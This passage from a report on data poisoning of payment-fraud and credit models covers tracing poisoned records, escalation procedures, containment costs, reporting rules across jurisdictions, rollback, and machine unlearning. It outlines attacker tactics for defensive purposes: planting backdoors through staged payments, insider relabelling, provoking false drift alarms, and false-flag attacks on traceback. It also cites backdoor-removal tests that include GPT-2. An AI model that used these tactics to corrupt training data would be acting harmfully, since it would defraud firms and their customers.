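2. **Estimate each record's effect.** For every training record, the software calculates how the parameters in the model's final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from it. "Learned nothing" means giving every class the same probability.
3. **Form two clusters.** Records that would change the parameters in similar ways go into the same cluster.
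4. **Make the model forget a cluster.** The software adjusts a copy of the model until it gives equal probabilities for that cluster's records but still classifies the rest correctly. This approximates retraining without them.
5. **Repeat the wrong decision.** If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and the software discards it.
6. **Divide what remains.** The process continues until the software can neither split nor discard any more records. It reports those that are left as the poison.

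If *F* is the original model, *F⁻* the copy, *x* the misjudged input and *y* the wrong answer, the test in step 5 is

ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F⁻*(*x*), *y*)

where ℓ is a loss that is small when the model is confident in *y*. In one image test, the loss was 0.09 for the original model and 0.02 after it forgot an innocent cluster. After it forgot a poisoned cluster, the loss jumped to 6.91.

Examining records in groups is important because one poisoned record usually has little effect alone. Shan and colleagues tested influence functions, which estimate each record's effect separately, on a simple image attack, and both precision and recall were below 69%. Their own method achieved at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall in every test, across six attacks on image and malware classifiers.

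The software test is the closest to payment data, with 600,000 training files described by 2,351 features. In that test, traceback reached 99.2% precision and 98.2% recall in about an hour, while an adapted backdoor defence called Spectral Signature reached only 2.1% precision. Traceback was also difficult to evade. In a face-recognition test, disguising the poison lowered traceback's precision to 95.9% but also cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%.

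Traceback can also help distinguish poisoning from evasion. If making the model forget either of the first two clusters changes the wrong decision, the software rules out poisoning as the cause. In tests on four kinds of evasion attack and on ordinary errors, across five datasets, it never wrongly reported poisoning.

The method may work less well for a fraud team. It starts from a decision the firm already knows is wrong, so the team may have to wait weeks for a dispute. It also looks for the cause of one event, so it may miss a separate attack on the same model. Fraud data are extremely unbalanced, and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that traceback performed less well when the training data were unbalanced. Equal probabilities may also be a poor way to represent "no knowledge" when only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent.

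*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found that the approximate forgetting in step 4 differs considerably from real retraining, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. It also found that removing one contributor's data at a time failed when two contributors supplied the same poison, even with exact removal under idealised conditions.

Their alternative, UTrace, ranks contributors by comparing the parameter changes associated with the wrong decision with those associated with each contributor's most relevant records. It does this without making the model forget anything. They designed it for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data, and tested it against ten attacks on image, text and malware data. A payment firm could treat each merchant, supplier or reviewer as a contributor, which would give investigators a more useful list than thousands of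 separate records.

Both methods depend on gradients, which measure how a small change in a parameter would affect the loss. Many fraud teams use decision-tree models, which have no final layer of parameters from which to calculate gradients. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) explains that the usual influence functions don't apply directly to trees either.

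Researchers have since adapted several influence methods to trees. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) found that measuring the effect of leaving out one record at a time performed consistently poorly. BoostIn, a faster method, was the best at choosing labels whose corruption would most damage the model. A fraud team could use it to rank suspect records, but the test did not involve finding an attacker's records.

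Clustering may also help. In a small poisoning test on models with smooth losses, Pradhan and colleagues found that a standard outlier detector identified none of the poisoned records. When they clustered the training data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two held almost 70% of the poisoned records. For a tree model, the firm can group records by merchant, device, reviewer and date, then retrain without the most suspicious groups. This is slower than traceback, but it does not rely on approximate forgetting.

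### Proof of intent

None of these tests can establish whether someone corrupted the data on purpose. A tired reviewer might change the same labels as a bribed one, and a merchant may be linked to eleven others because one family owns them all. Even if the model's behaviour disappears when the firm retrains it without the suspect records, this shows only that those records caused the behaviour, not that anyone intended it.

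Evidence is stronger when it connects a person to both the records and the benefit. Investigators might find messages that arrange the label changes, or payments from a fraud ring to the reviewer who made them. With a backdoor, one group might submit harmless payments with a rare combination of fields, wait for the next model release, and then use that combination only in frauds. That sequence is hard to explain as an accident. An access log entry is weaker evidence because it only identifies an account, and someone may have stolen the password.

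A firm should be especially careful about using traceback to accuse anyone. Even at 99% precision, a list of 2,400 suspect records would include about 24 innocent ones. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which the attacker causes a wrong decision designed so that traceback points to an innocent data supplier. They recommend reliable provenance records and human confirmation before any lasting decision.

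The firm can act to protect its customers without proof of intent. In the earlier cost example, an undetected attack could cost $90,000 and responding to a false alert cost $3,000. At a 17% probability of poisoning, the expected loss from doing nothing is about $15,000, so temporary containment is worthwhile. Leaving the suspect records out of the next training run is easy to reverse and makes sense whether the labels are malicious or merely wrong. Dismissing an employee or closing a merchant's account requires much stronger evidence.

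## Escalating an alert and limiting the damage

A firm usually has to act before it knows whether anyone poisoned its data, because an investigation can take days while the live model keeps making decisions. An escalation procedure sets out in advance who may take which actions during that time. Without one, an analyst who finds altered fraud labels on a Friday evening must first work out who can authorise a response.

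General guides to AI incidents supply only part of such a procedure. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample playbook for poisoned training data, in which software scans the training set for shifts and odd labels, and a person then reviews the anomaly scores and judges whether poisoning is likely. The playbook ends before containment. The framework also deals mainly with language models and the systems built around them, though much of its advice on roles and evidence applies to fraud models too.

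### Four levels of response

The table gives an illustrative procedure for the invented firm. Each level adds to the actions that the level below permits.

| Level | Trigger | Owner | Time limit | Permitted actions | Condition for stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyst check | The monitor opens a case | Monitoring analyst | One working day | Copy the evidence, recount the figures, read sample records | An ordinary cause explains the whole change, and a second person agrees |
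| 2. Joint investigation | The analyst finds no ordinary cause in time, or there is a strong signal such as an unapproved bulk label change | Model owner, or security if the model team or reviewers are suspects | Two working days | Freeze retraining, quarantine suspect records, review extra payments | Version comparisons and re-reviewed labels show no unexplained harm |
| 3. Suspected poisoning | Expected loss exceeds €25,000 before the investigation ends, or someone has tampered with logs or files | Incident commander from security | Four hours to decide on containment, then a daily review | Limit a segment, add authentication, block a source, use an older model or fixed rules in one segment | The firm has cut off the suspect source, and a week of audits in the segment finds normal fraud |
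| 4. Firm-wide incident | Several models or business lines are affected, the original records are unreliable, or many customers cannot pay | Chief risk officer | One hour to convene | Replace a model everywhere, suspend a product | Every affected model has a tested substitute, and legal has recorded each reporting decision |

A case that reaches its time limit without an answer should move up a level automatically. Otherwise a busy or dishonest owner could leave it open for weeks. Anyone on the case may raise the level, but lowering it should require a written reason and the agreement of someone with a different manager. Each containment measure needs its own end date and test for removal, so that nobody removes it just because the case has moved down a level.

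Suppose the monitor opens a case about gift-card purchases at the invented firm. The analyst finds a batch of fraud labels that someone changed without an approved request, which raises the case to level 2. If the firm then estimates that a real attack would cost it €40,000 a day, the expected loss raises the case to level 3, even though poisoning is still unlikely.

### Who joins, and who may close a case

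From level 2, the model owner, who is the manager responsible for the model's performance, explains recent changes and runs the comparisons between versions, while fraud operations reviews payments and looks for a new criminal pattern. Security protects the logs and checks whether someone has stolen an employee's password. Independent validation repeats the important tests on its own copy of the data.

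The legal team joins at level 3 because reporting deadlines may already be running. It also checks that a limit on one segment does not discriminate unlawfully. Senior managers hear about every level 3 case and take charge at level 4, where the response could disrupt customers across the firm.

The Coalition for Secure AI's example matrix makes one incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, which is a good arrangement when minutes matter. But it makes the AI engineer both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation, which would be a mistake in a poisoning case if the engineer had access to the training data. It also requires only that legal staff be informed when someone declares an incident, but a bank with a reporting deadline of a few hours should consult them at that point.

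Nobody who can edit labels should close an alert alone. A bribed reviewer could relabel frauds as legitimate, then mark the resulting alert as harmless. Firms also use past false alerts to tune their thresholds, so a run of wrongly closed cases could lead them to make the monitor less sensitive.

The case system should enforce this rule. It can check whether the person closing the case had permission to edit labels at any time in the past year, and if so require a second signature from another reporting line. The check covers a year because an employee may have changed jobs since editing the labels used to train the live model. A small firm without a separate validation team could ask someone in finance to countersign. Internal audit can sample closed cases afterwards, which fits the Federal Reserve's view that auditors should evaluate model risk practices without duplicating validation.

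### What each containment measure stops

After copying the evidence, which the Coalition for Secure AI also advises doing before containment, the incident team can choose among seven main measures.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze retraining | New poison entering the next model | Any poison in the live model | The model falls behind new kinds of fraud |
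| Block a data source | More records or false values from that source | Records already in the training set | Honest merchants lose business, or the live model loses a field it needs |
| Lower limits in one segment | Large losses on each payment or account | Many small frauds, and fraud elsewhere | Refused or reduced purchases |
| Extra authentication | Fraud by someone who has only stolen card details | Fraud by account holders, dishonest merchants or people who control the victim's phone | Abandoned purchases |
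| Manual review | Frauds that a person can recognise | Frauds that look normal to reviewers | Staff time and delayed payments |
| Older model | Harm from records added after its training | Earlier poison, and new frauds it never learned | More missed fraud or false alarms in other segments |
| Fixed rules | The behaviour that the rules describe | Anything just outside the rules | Crude refusals, and limits that fraudsters can discover |

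Freezing retraining protects the next version of a model but does not repair a live model that is already poisoned. The live model will go on approving the attacker's payments until the firm changes it or puts another control in front of it. At the invented firm, a freeze of one cycle does little harm. If the firm skips one monthly release, the newest record behind its live model will be up to four months old instead of three.

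The freeze also has to cover features that the firm calculates from labels. If the pipeline updates each merchant's past fraud rate every night, an insider can still lower a dishonest merchant's scores by relabelling its frauds as legitimate, without anyone retraining the model. For a model that reads labelled examples at decision time, the equivalent step is to stop adding to the example store.

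A limit on the amount or number of purchases does not depend on the model's score, so it can restrict an attacker's payments even if the model is poisoned. For instance, the invented firm might allow each new account no more than €200 of gift cards a day. Lowering the model's cut-off may be less effective, because a poisoned model may give the attacker's payments some of the lowest scores in the segment. The stricter cut-off would then mostly hold honest payments with slightly suspicious scores.

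Manual review is also independent of the score, but a firm can soon run out of staff to do it. The invented firm processes 1,000 gift-card purchases a day and, after the suspected poisoning, holds only ten of them for review. If it reviewed the other 990 as well, its daily reviews would rise from 460 to 1,450, about three times the normal workload. Rushed reviewers would also produce unreliable labels for a later training set. The firm would do better to review purchases above a certain amount and a random sample of the rest.

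An older model is most useful in a single segment. In the earlier example, the May version caught 40 of 50 gift-card frauds and the June version caught 18. The firm could use the May version for gift-card purchases only and keep the June version for everything else. It would set the May version's cut-off to hold the usual 50 purchases a day. The firm should first check that the May version still receives every field in the form it expects.

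The firm needs to run a similar test before blocking a supplier's data, since a model may treat a blank field as a sign of safety. It can blank the field in last month's payments and see which scores change. If this distorts the scores, the firm can instead fill the field with a typical value for every customer until the investigation ends.

### Deciding whether a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a real attack would cost the invented firm €40,000 a day, through about 80 extra frauds averaging €500 each. The investigation will take five days. After the first suspicious finding, the chance of poisoning is about 17%, or 16.7% before rounding. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

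0.167 × €40,000 × 5 ≈ €33,000

Limits in the affected segment would cost €15,000 over the five days, so they are worthwhile if they prevent more than about 45% of the expected €33,000 loss. Replacing the model for every payment would cost €100,000 in missed fraud elsewhere, false alarms and urgent testing. That is about three times the expected loss, so the firm should not do it on this evidence.

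The next table assumes that the limits would prevent 80% of the loss and the full replacement would prevent all of it. The probabilities come from the earlier investigation example, including the 67% that follows from a higher starting estimate.

| Chance of poisoning | Expected loss over five days | Net gain from segment limits | Net gain from replacing the model everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (alert only) | €800 | −€14,000 | −€99,000 |
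| 17% (one strong finding) | €33,000 | €12,000 | −€67,000 |
| 67% (the same finding, higher starting estimate) | €134,000 | €92,000 | €34,000 |
| 91% (two independent findings) | €182,000 | €130,000 | €82,000 |

Replacing the model everywhere is better than doing nothing when the chance of poisoning is above 50%, but in this example it is never better than the limits. A team that compares each measure only with doing nothing could therefore choose one that is far too expensive. At a 91% chance of poisoning, full replacement becomes the better choice only if the limits would prevent less than about 53% of the loss, perhaps because the poison affects several segments.

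The limits remain worthwhile as long as the chance of poisoning is above about 9%, so the firm doesn't need a precise probability. It should recalculate each day, because the evidence and the number of days left both change. It should also add any harm that the loss figure omits, such as a poisoned model refusing honest customers.

### Actions that software may take alone

Financial firms have good reason to give one person on call the authority to contain an attack. In a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation on AI, the Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns that AI helps attackers find weaknesses so quickly that managers must decide faster than committees were designed to. Some firms will want software to contain an attack immediately, but the need for speed is a weaker reason to do that, because poisoning usually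 works over weeks. At the invented firm, waiting an hour for a person to decide when the probability of poisoning is 17% has an expected cost of about €280.

Automatic limits on live payments would also respond mostly to false alerts. The segment limits cost €3,000 a day. After an ordinary alert, when the chance of poisoning is 0.4%, they could prevent an expected loss of at most €160 a day, about one-nineteenth of their cost.

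Software can reasonably take steps on its own that are easy to reverse and do not immediately affect customers. It can reject a candidate model, quarantine a batch of training records, postpone a scheduled retraining or suspend an account's right to change labels in bulk. A person should confirm or undo each step within one working day.

An attacker may try to provoke an automatic action. Korycki and Krawczyk's experiments showed that poisoned data can set off false drift alarms. Suppose every alarm made the invented firm return to an older model. A gang that knew that model's weaknesses could send a burst of odd but harmless payments, wait for the switch, and then commit the frauds that the older model misses. A dishonest merchant might use the same method to get a competitor's payments blocked. Repeated freezes could also help an attacker by keeping the live model out of date.

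If the firm does allow automatic action on live payments, it can require two signals from different sources first. One should be hard for an outsider to produce, such as a label edit with no matching case. The firm can limit the action to one segment and 200 extra holds a day, and make it expire after 12 hours. After two automatic freezes in 60 days, the software should call someone instead of freezing payments automatically. These rules need the same protection from insiders as the alert thresholds.

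### US model risk guidance

In the United States, the main supervisory text on models is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies in April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that banks had built their model controls around, and SR 21-8, which covered anti-money-laundering models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

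SR 26-2 is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but it may also matter to smaller banks whose models are unusually complex or widespread. It covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which includes most fraud and credit models. It excludes simple rule-based software, so it does not cover fixed rules that a bank uses to replace a poisoned model, although the agencies still expect suitable governance for such tools.

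The guidance describes checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it, or add an overlay, which is a manual correction to its output. A good monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems after approval. The guidance doesn't mention data poisoning, and its list of changes doesn't appear to include deliberate tampering. Its advice on aggregate risk is still useful. Several models may depend on the same data, so a bank that finds poisoned records should check every model trained on them.

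The agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from this non-binding guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 still allows for action over violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model risk management. A bank that ignored strong evidence of poisoning could therefore face supervisory action. The OCC expects the agencies to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

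### The Treasury-backed framework

The US Treasury published the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026, after work with more than 100 financial institutions. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by contributors to the framework, reports that 21 of the 230 control objectives apply to a firm at the earliest stage of AI adoption, and all of them apply to a firm that uses AI throughout its business. Each objective comes with five sample controls and four examples of evidence.

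The framework keeps the numbering of NIST's general AI risk framework, which helps a firm find the objectives relevant to poisoning. NIST puts security and resilience under Measure 2.7, ways to deactivate a system that is not working as intended under Manage 2.4, and the tracking of incidents and recovery under Manage 4.3. According to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026), one financial objective, Measure 2.10.1, calls for mechanisms to manage incidents such as data breaches. But that objective focuses on privacy, so a firm could meet it and still have no plan for a reviewer who flips labels.

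ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) describes other objectives that fit better, which call for AI-specific monitoring and escalation and for tracking security incidents at suppliers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. Lowenstein Sandler sells advice on the subject, but these are good questions for testing the four-level procedure. A financial firm should be able to show the case log, the second signature and the time of each decision.

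KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the framework's references, but regulators replaced it two months after the framework appeared. A bank that has mapped its controls to both documents should recheck the mapping.

### US reporting duties

Federal rules in force since 2022 require a bank to notify its main federal regulator of certain computer-security incidents within 36 hours. The incident must have actually harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. It must also have materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or be reasonably likely to do so. The operations that count are services to a material portion of customers, business lines whose failure would cause a material loss, and operations that matter to national financial stability.

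The 36 hours start when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred, rather than when it receives an unexplained alert. The rule does not require proof of a deliberate attack, so a bank should not wait for such proof before making that determination. Companies that provide services to banks must separately notify affected banks as soon as possible about an incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more.

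Poisoning that costs a large bank €40,000 a day would probably not be reportable under the 36-hour test by itself. But the disruption from a bad response could make it reportable, for example if the bank switched to an old model and refused a large share of its customers' payments.

Banks must also file suspicious activity reports about suspected crimes. They generally have 30 days after first detecting the relevant facts, or up to 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. Most suspected crimes must be reported only above a minimum amount, but that minimum does not apply when a bank suspects one of its own employees. A bank might therefore have to report a bribed reviewer long before the losses became material.

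### European rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment institutions and most other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must send an initial notification of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

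An incident is normally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of several thresholds, which include an actual or likely cost above €100,000, a duration of more than 24 hours, and certain kinds of harm to data integrity. At €40,000 a day, the invented attack would pass the cost threshold on the third day. If an insider altered labels over several weeks, the attack could also meet the duration and data thresholds. If an incident affects critical services, malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to data losses can make it major without a second threshold.

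DORA's basic definition of an incident requires a breach in the security of network and information systems. Staged purchases arrive through normal channels, so it is unclear whether they would count as a breach. But for banks and payment firms, DORA also covers payment-related incidents "whether ICT-related or not", so no information technology failure is needed. Staged payments that damage the integrity of payment data might fall under this wider definition. A firm may also voluntarily report a significant cyber threat that has not yet caused a major incident.

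The EU AI Act is more specific about poisoning but covers fewer models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attempts to manipulate training data. It also requires developers to reduce the risk of harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. A bank that builds its own credit model and puts it into service counts as the provider.

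The AI Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an explicit exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank may therefore have high-risk duties under the Act for its loan model but not for its payment-fraud model, even if one reviewer corrupted the labels for both. DORA would cover both models.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a poisoned credit model that unlawfully discriminated against applicants could qualify. Firms that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only these rights breaches under Article 73. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The monitoring and incident articles apply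 only to high-risk systems, so in practice they should begin to matter for credit scoring on the same date.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and China

Singapore has one of the shortest deadlines for reporting incidents. A bank must notify the Monetary Authority of Singapore within one hour of discovering a system malfunction or security breach that severely and widely affects its operations or materially affects its service to customers. It must also send an analysis of the cause and impact within 14 days. A suspicious batch of labels would not usually qualify. The authority proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025.

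A Hong Kong law on critical infrastructure, in effect since January 2026, requires designated operators to report a computer-security incident within 12 hours if it disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, their core function, and within 48 hours otherwise. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority also expects every bank to notify it promptly of significant incidents. Its 2019 principles on AI call for cybersecurity measures and a contingency plan, and a bank's containment measures would naturally go in that plan.

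China's rules for banks and insurers treat tampering with data as a possible data-security incident. Firms must make an initial report of a reportable incident within two hours and a written report within 24 hours. For incidents above a set level of severity, national cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 also require operators of critical infrastructure to report within one hour and most other network operators within four. A bank in China may therefore have to report the same event to more than one authority.

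### When suspected poisoning becomes reportable

Under these incident-reporting rules, whether a firm must report data poisoning depends on how it affected the data, the service, the customers or the firm's money. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further than these laws by treating any attack on a model's integrity as a breach for reporting purposes. Its advice to involve lawyers from each jurisdiction is sound, because reporting deadlines are counted from different moments.

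| Rule | What starts the clock | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US bank notification rule | The bank determines that a notification incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| US suspicious activity report | The bank first detects facts that call for a report | 30 days, or up to 60 with no suspect |
| EU DORA | The firm classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after awareness |
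| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days |
| Singapore | The bank discovers a relevant incident | 1 hour |
| Hong Kong critical infrastructure law | The operator becomes aware of the incident | 12 or 48 hours |
| China, banks and insurers | A reportable data-security incident occurs | 2 hours |

EU data protection law may add another deadline. If someone breaches security and alters personal data, the firm has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless harm to individuals is unlikely. A false fraud label on a named customer could require notification, particularly if it led the firm to refuse that person a payment or a loan.

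At the invented firm, legal should make its first written decision on reporting when a case reaches level 3, and review it daily. The record should state when staff first noticed the problem, what facts they had, and why the firm reported or waited. If the firm reports early, it can describe poisoning as one possible cause and correct the account later. It should not leave an incident unclassified to gain time, since a regulator can see from the case log what staff knew and when.

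If a bank files a suspicious activity report, US law forbids it from telling the people involved, so investigators should keep the report out of any case notes that the suspected reviewer or the reviewer's colleagues can read.

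## Restoring the model and correcting past decisions

Once a firm confirms that poisoned records changed a model, it needs to replace the model with one trained without them and find the decisions that the poisoned model got wrong. Both tasks start from a restart point, the latest data and model version that the firm has good reason to believe are clean. This point is often months before the alert.

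### Choosing a clean restart point

Suppose the hypothetical firm releases a new version of its model on the first of each month, trained on records at least 60 days old. After a June alert about gift cards, investigators trace the damage to the twelve linked merchants that began trading in March. They also find a thirteenth merchant that shared a device with the others and was probably a trial run.

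| Date | Event | Newest training record |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | The trial merchant takes its first payment | |
| March 1 | The March version goes live | December 31 |
| March 2 | The twelve merchants begin trading | |
| April 1 | The April version goes live, with 12 days of the trial merchant's payments | January 31 |
| May 1 | The May version goes live, with the twelve merchants' first day of payments | March 2 |
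| June 1 | The June version goes live, with a month of their payments | April 2 |
| June 9 | The monitor raises an alert | |
| June 12 | The firm moves gift-card purchases to the May version | |
| June 23 | Investigators confirm poisoning | |

The alert came 140 days after the first poisoned record. By then three versions had been trained on suspect payments, so the firm should restart from the March version and its training data. The May version still catches 40 of the 50 gift-card frauds in the trusted set, so the firm can use it temporarily but should not treat it as clean.

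Label delay lengthens the suspect period at both ends. Without the 60-day wait, the February version would have trained on the January payments, and the damage might have shown up two months sooner. At the other end, the frauds that the June version approved will not settle until August, and unless someone corrects their labels, most will enter the September version's training set as legitimate. The suspect period therefore lasts until the firm has checked the last payments that an affected version approved.

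If an insider changed labels, the date of the edit matters more than the date of the payment in working out which versions of the model were affected. Relabelling a January fraud on May 20 would affect the June version but not the May one.

Investigators may not have found the earliest suspect record. Before relying on the March version, the firm should have reviewers check a sample of labels from the months before January 20 and compare the March version with older ones on the trusted set. If a slow attack has left no clean version, the firm will have to rebuild its training data from the original records.

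### What the firm must have kept

AWS's guidance page *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping past versions of training data and models so that a team can return to one known to be good. A team needs only a saved model file to roll back, but much more to correct the data and retrain.

| Keep | Needed to |
|---|---|
| Original payment, application and account records | Rebuild features without relying on a corrupted table |
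| Every label, with the date, author and evidence for each change | Recreate the labels as they stood on any date |
| Feature values at the time of each decision, and the code that calculated them | Rescore old decisions fairly |
| A list of the records and label versions in each training set | Find every version that learned from a suspect record |
| Training code, settings, random seeds and software versions | Make sure a difference after retraining comes from the data |
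| Model files, cut-offs and release dates | Run an old version and identify the decisions it made |

The invented firm should keep all of this for at least two years, because a slow attack could run for a year before anyone noticed. It can save space by storing lists of record numbers instead of a new copy of 3 million records each month, provided nobody can edit the originals. US lenders already have to keep most consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. Data protection law may require the firm to delete some personal data sooner, so it should log those deletions in case a mismatch between the rebuilt training set and the old one looks like tampering.

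### Rollback and clean retraining

Returning to the March version is the fastest repair because the model already exists. But if the firm were still using it on July 15, its newest training record would be 196 days old, compared with 74 days for a model retrained on July 1 without the suspect records. The March version is therefore more useful as a benchmark for the new model than as a permanent replacement.

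Retraining from scratch removes the influence of every record the firm leaves out. As in the investigation, the firm must first recalculate any features that depend on labels.

The main weakness of retraining without the poisoned records is that some may go undetected. Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of a training set and found that the harm remained even after they retrained without 80% of the manipulated records. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why this problem is worst for backdoors. All the poisoned records share one pattern, so the model can relearn it from the few that remain. Randomly wrong labels share no pattern, so each one that remains does little harm beyond its own record.

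When in doubt, the firm should therefore leave out whole groups of records. Suppose new gift-card merchants supplied 12,000 payments during the suspect period, and investigators can tie 2,400 of them to the attack. Leaving out all 12,000 discards 9,600 probably honest records, only 0.3% of a month's data. The new model will be trained on less data about new merchants, so the firm should review more of their payments for a while. The firm should still train the model on the confirmed frauds, with corrected labels.

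### Machine unlearning and sharded training

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen records from a trained model without full retraining. Researchers developed it mostly to protect privacy, because people can ask a company to delete their data. Some methods guarantee the same result as retraining, while others only approximate it.

The best-known exact method is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe it as follows:

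1. **Shard.** Divide the training data into separate parts, so that each record is in only one.
2. **Isolate.** Train a separate model on each shard.
3. **Slice.** Feed each model its shard in stages and save a copy before each stage.
4. **Aggregate.** Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove a record, the firm retrains only the model for that record's shard, from the last copy saved before the model was trained on that record. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points.

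Sharding saves time only if the deletions leave some shards untouched. If a firm spreads *n* bad records at random over *S* shards, the expected share of untouched shards is

(1 − 1/*S*)ⁿ

With 20 shards and 60 records, this is about 5%, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the advantage disappears at about three deletions per shard. The invented firm's 2,400 suspect payments would almost certainly reach all 20 shards. The firm could put linked merchants in the same shard, but only if it already knew they were linked. Each model would also train on only about 300 of a month's 6,000 frauds.

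### Tests of unlearning on poisoned models

The most direct test of approximate methods had discouraging results. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them on an image classifier trained on 50,000 photographs and on GPT-2, a small language model, trained on 25,000 film reviews. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the data and gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

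In one attack, 1,250 poisoned photographs cut the image model's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without them gave 89.2%. The best unlearning method, which continued training on the remaining photographs, reached 86.7%. Two methods that partly or wholly reversed the training on the poisoned photographs left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

Continued training usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images, although it looked like a reasonable repair in that test and kept overall accuracy close to that of a retrained model. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

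Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary records, so a short repair can't undo the shift. Poisoned records also move the parameters in directions that further training on clean data barely affects.

Later results are more promising. Schoepf and colleagues' method adds new neurons to a network, steers the corruption into them and then removes them. It performed well on two image datasets with anywhere from 10% to 100% of the bad records identified. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly eliminating backdoors with a small set of similarly corrupted examples and without the original training data. These results suggest that unlearning may be most valuable when a firm has found only some of the poison, which is when retraining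 works least well. However, both methods modify neural networks and can't be applied directly to decision trees.

### What applies to boosted trees

Many fraud and credit models use boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Pawelczyk's results provide little evidence about these models either way, because the methods tested adjust a neural network's parameters. Boosted trees are difficult to correct because removing a record can change one tree and therefore every tree after it. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its method for XGBoost updates only the values at the ends of the branches, so it can't correct a bad split higher up.

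Methods that rebuild the affected parts of the trees do better. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four datasets and then removed them. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to within about four percentage points of its rate on a clean model. On a separate credit dataset of 105,000 records, deleting 1% of the records took 0.36 seconds, while training the whole model took 1.8 seconds. They did not test a backdoor on the credit data.

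In *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*, Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026) adapted SISA to boosted trees. On one dataset, about 220 poisoned records among 2.2 million created a backdoor that worked every time. Full retraining took four seconds and cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.09%. With five shards, unlearning took less than one second and cut the success rate in the infected shard's model from 100% to 1.6%. Even before unlearning, the other four models outvoted the infected one. But the researchers had deliberately put all the poison in one shard, and an attacker's records would normally be spread over all five.

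*FUTURE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles larger deletions, up to 40% of the data, but its backdoor test reports only accuracy on clean records, which doesn't show whether the backdoor was removed.

For boosted trees, full retraining is usually better than unlearning. The hypothetical firm's model takes an hour to train, and unlearning would save most of that hour in a repair that takes weeks of investigation and testing. Unlearning makes more sense for a large neural network that takes days to train, or for a shared model whose partners cannot easily retrain it together.

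### Conditions for return to service

Before the repaired model returns, the firm should require all of the following:

- **The route is closed.** The firm has blocked the merchants, removed the insider's access or repaired the pipeline, and someone outside the affected team has confirmed it.
- **The affected segment has recovered.** On the trusted set, the new model catches about as many gift-card frauds as the March version does.
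- **It also catches frauds from the attack itself.** The firm should keep some of these out of training for this test, because 50 frauds in the trusted set are too few to reveal a small remaining weakness.
- **No other segment has become worse.** Leaving out thousands of records can damage the model elsewhere.
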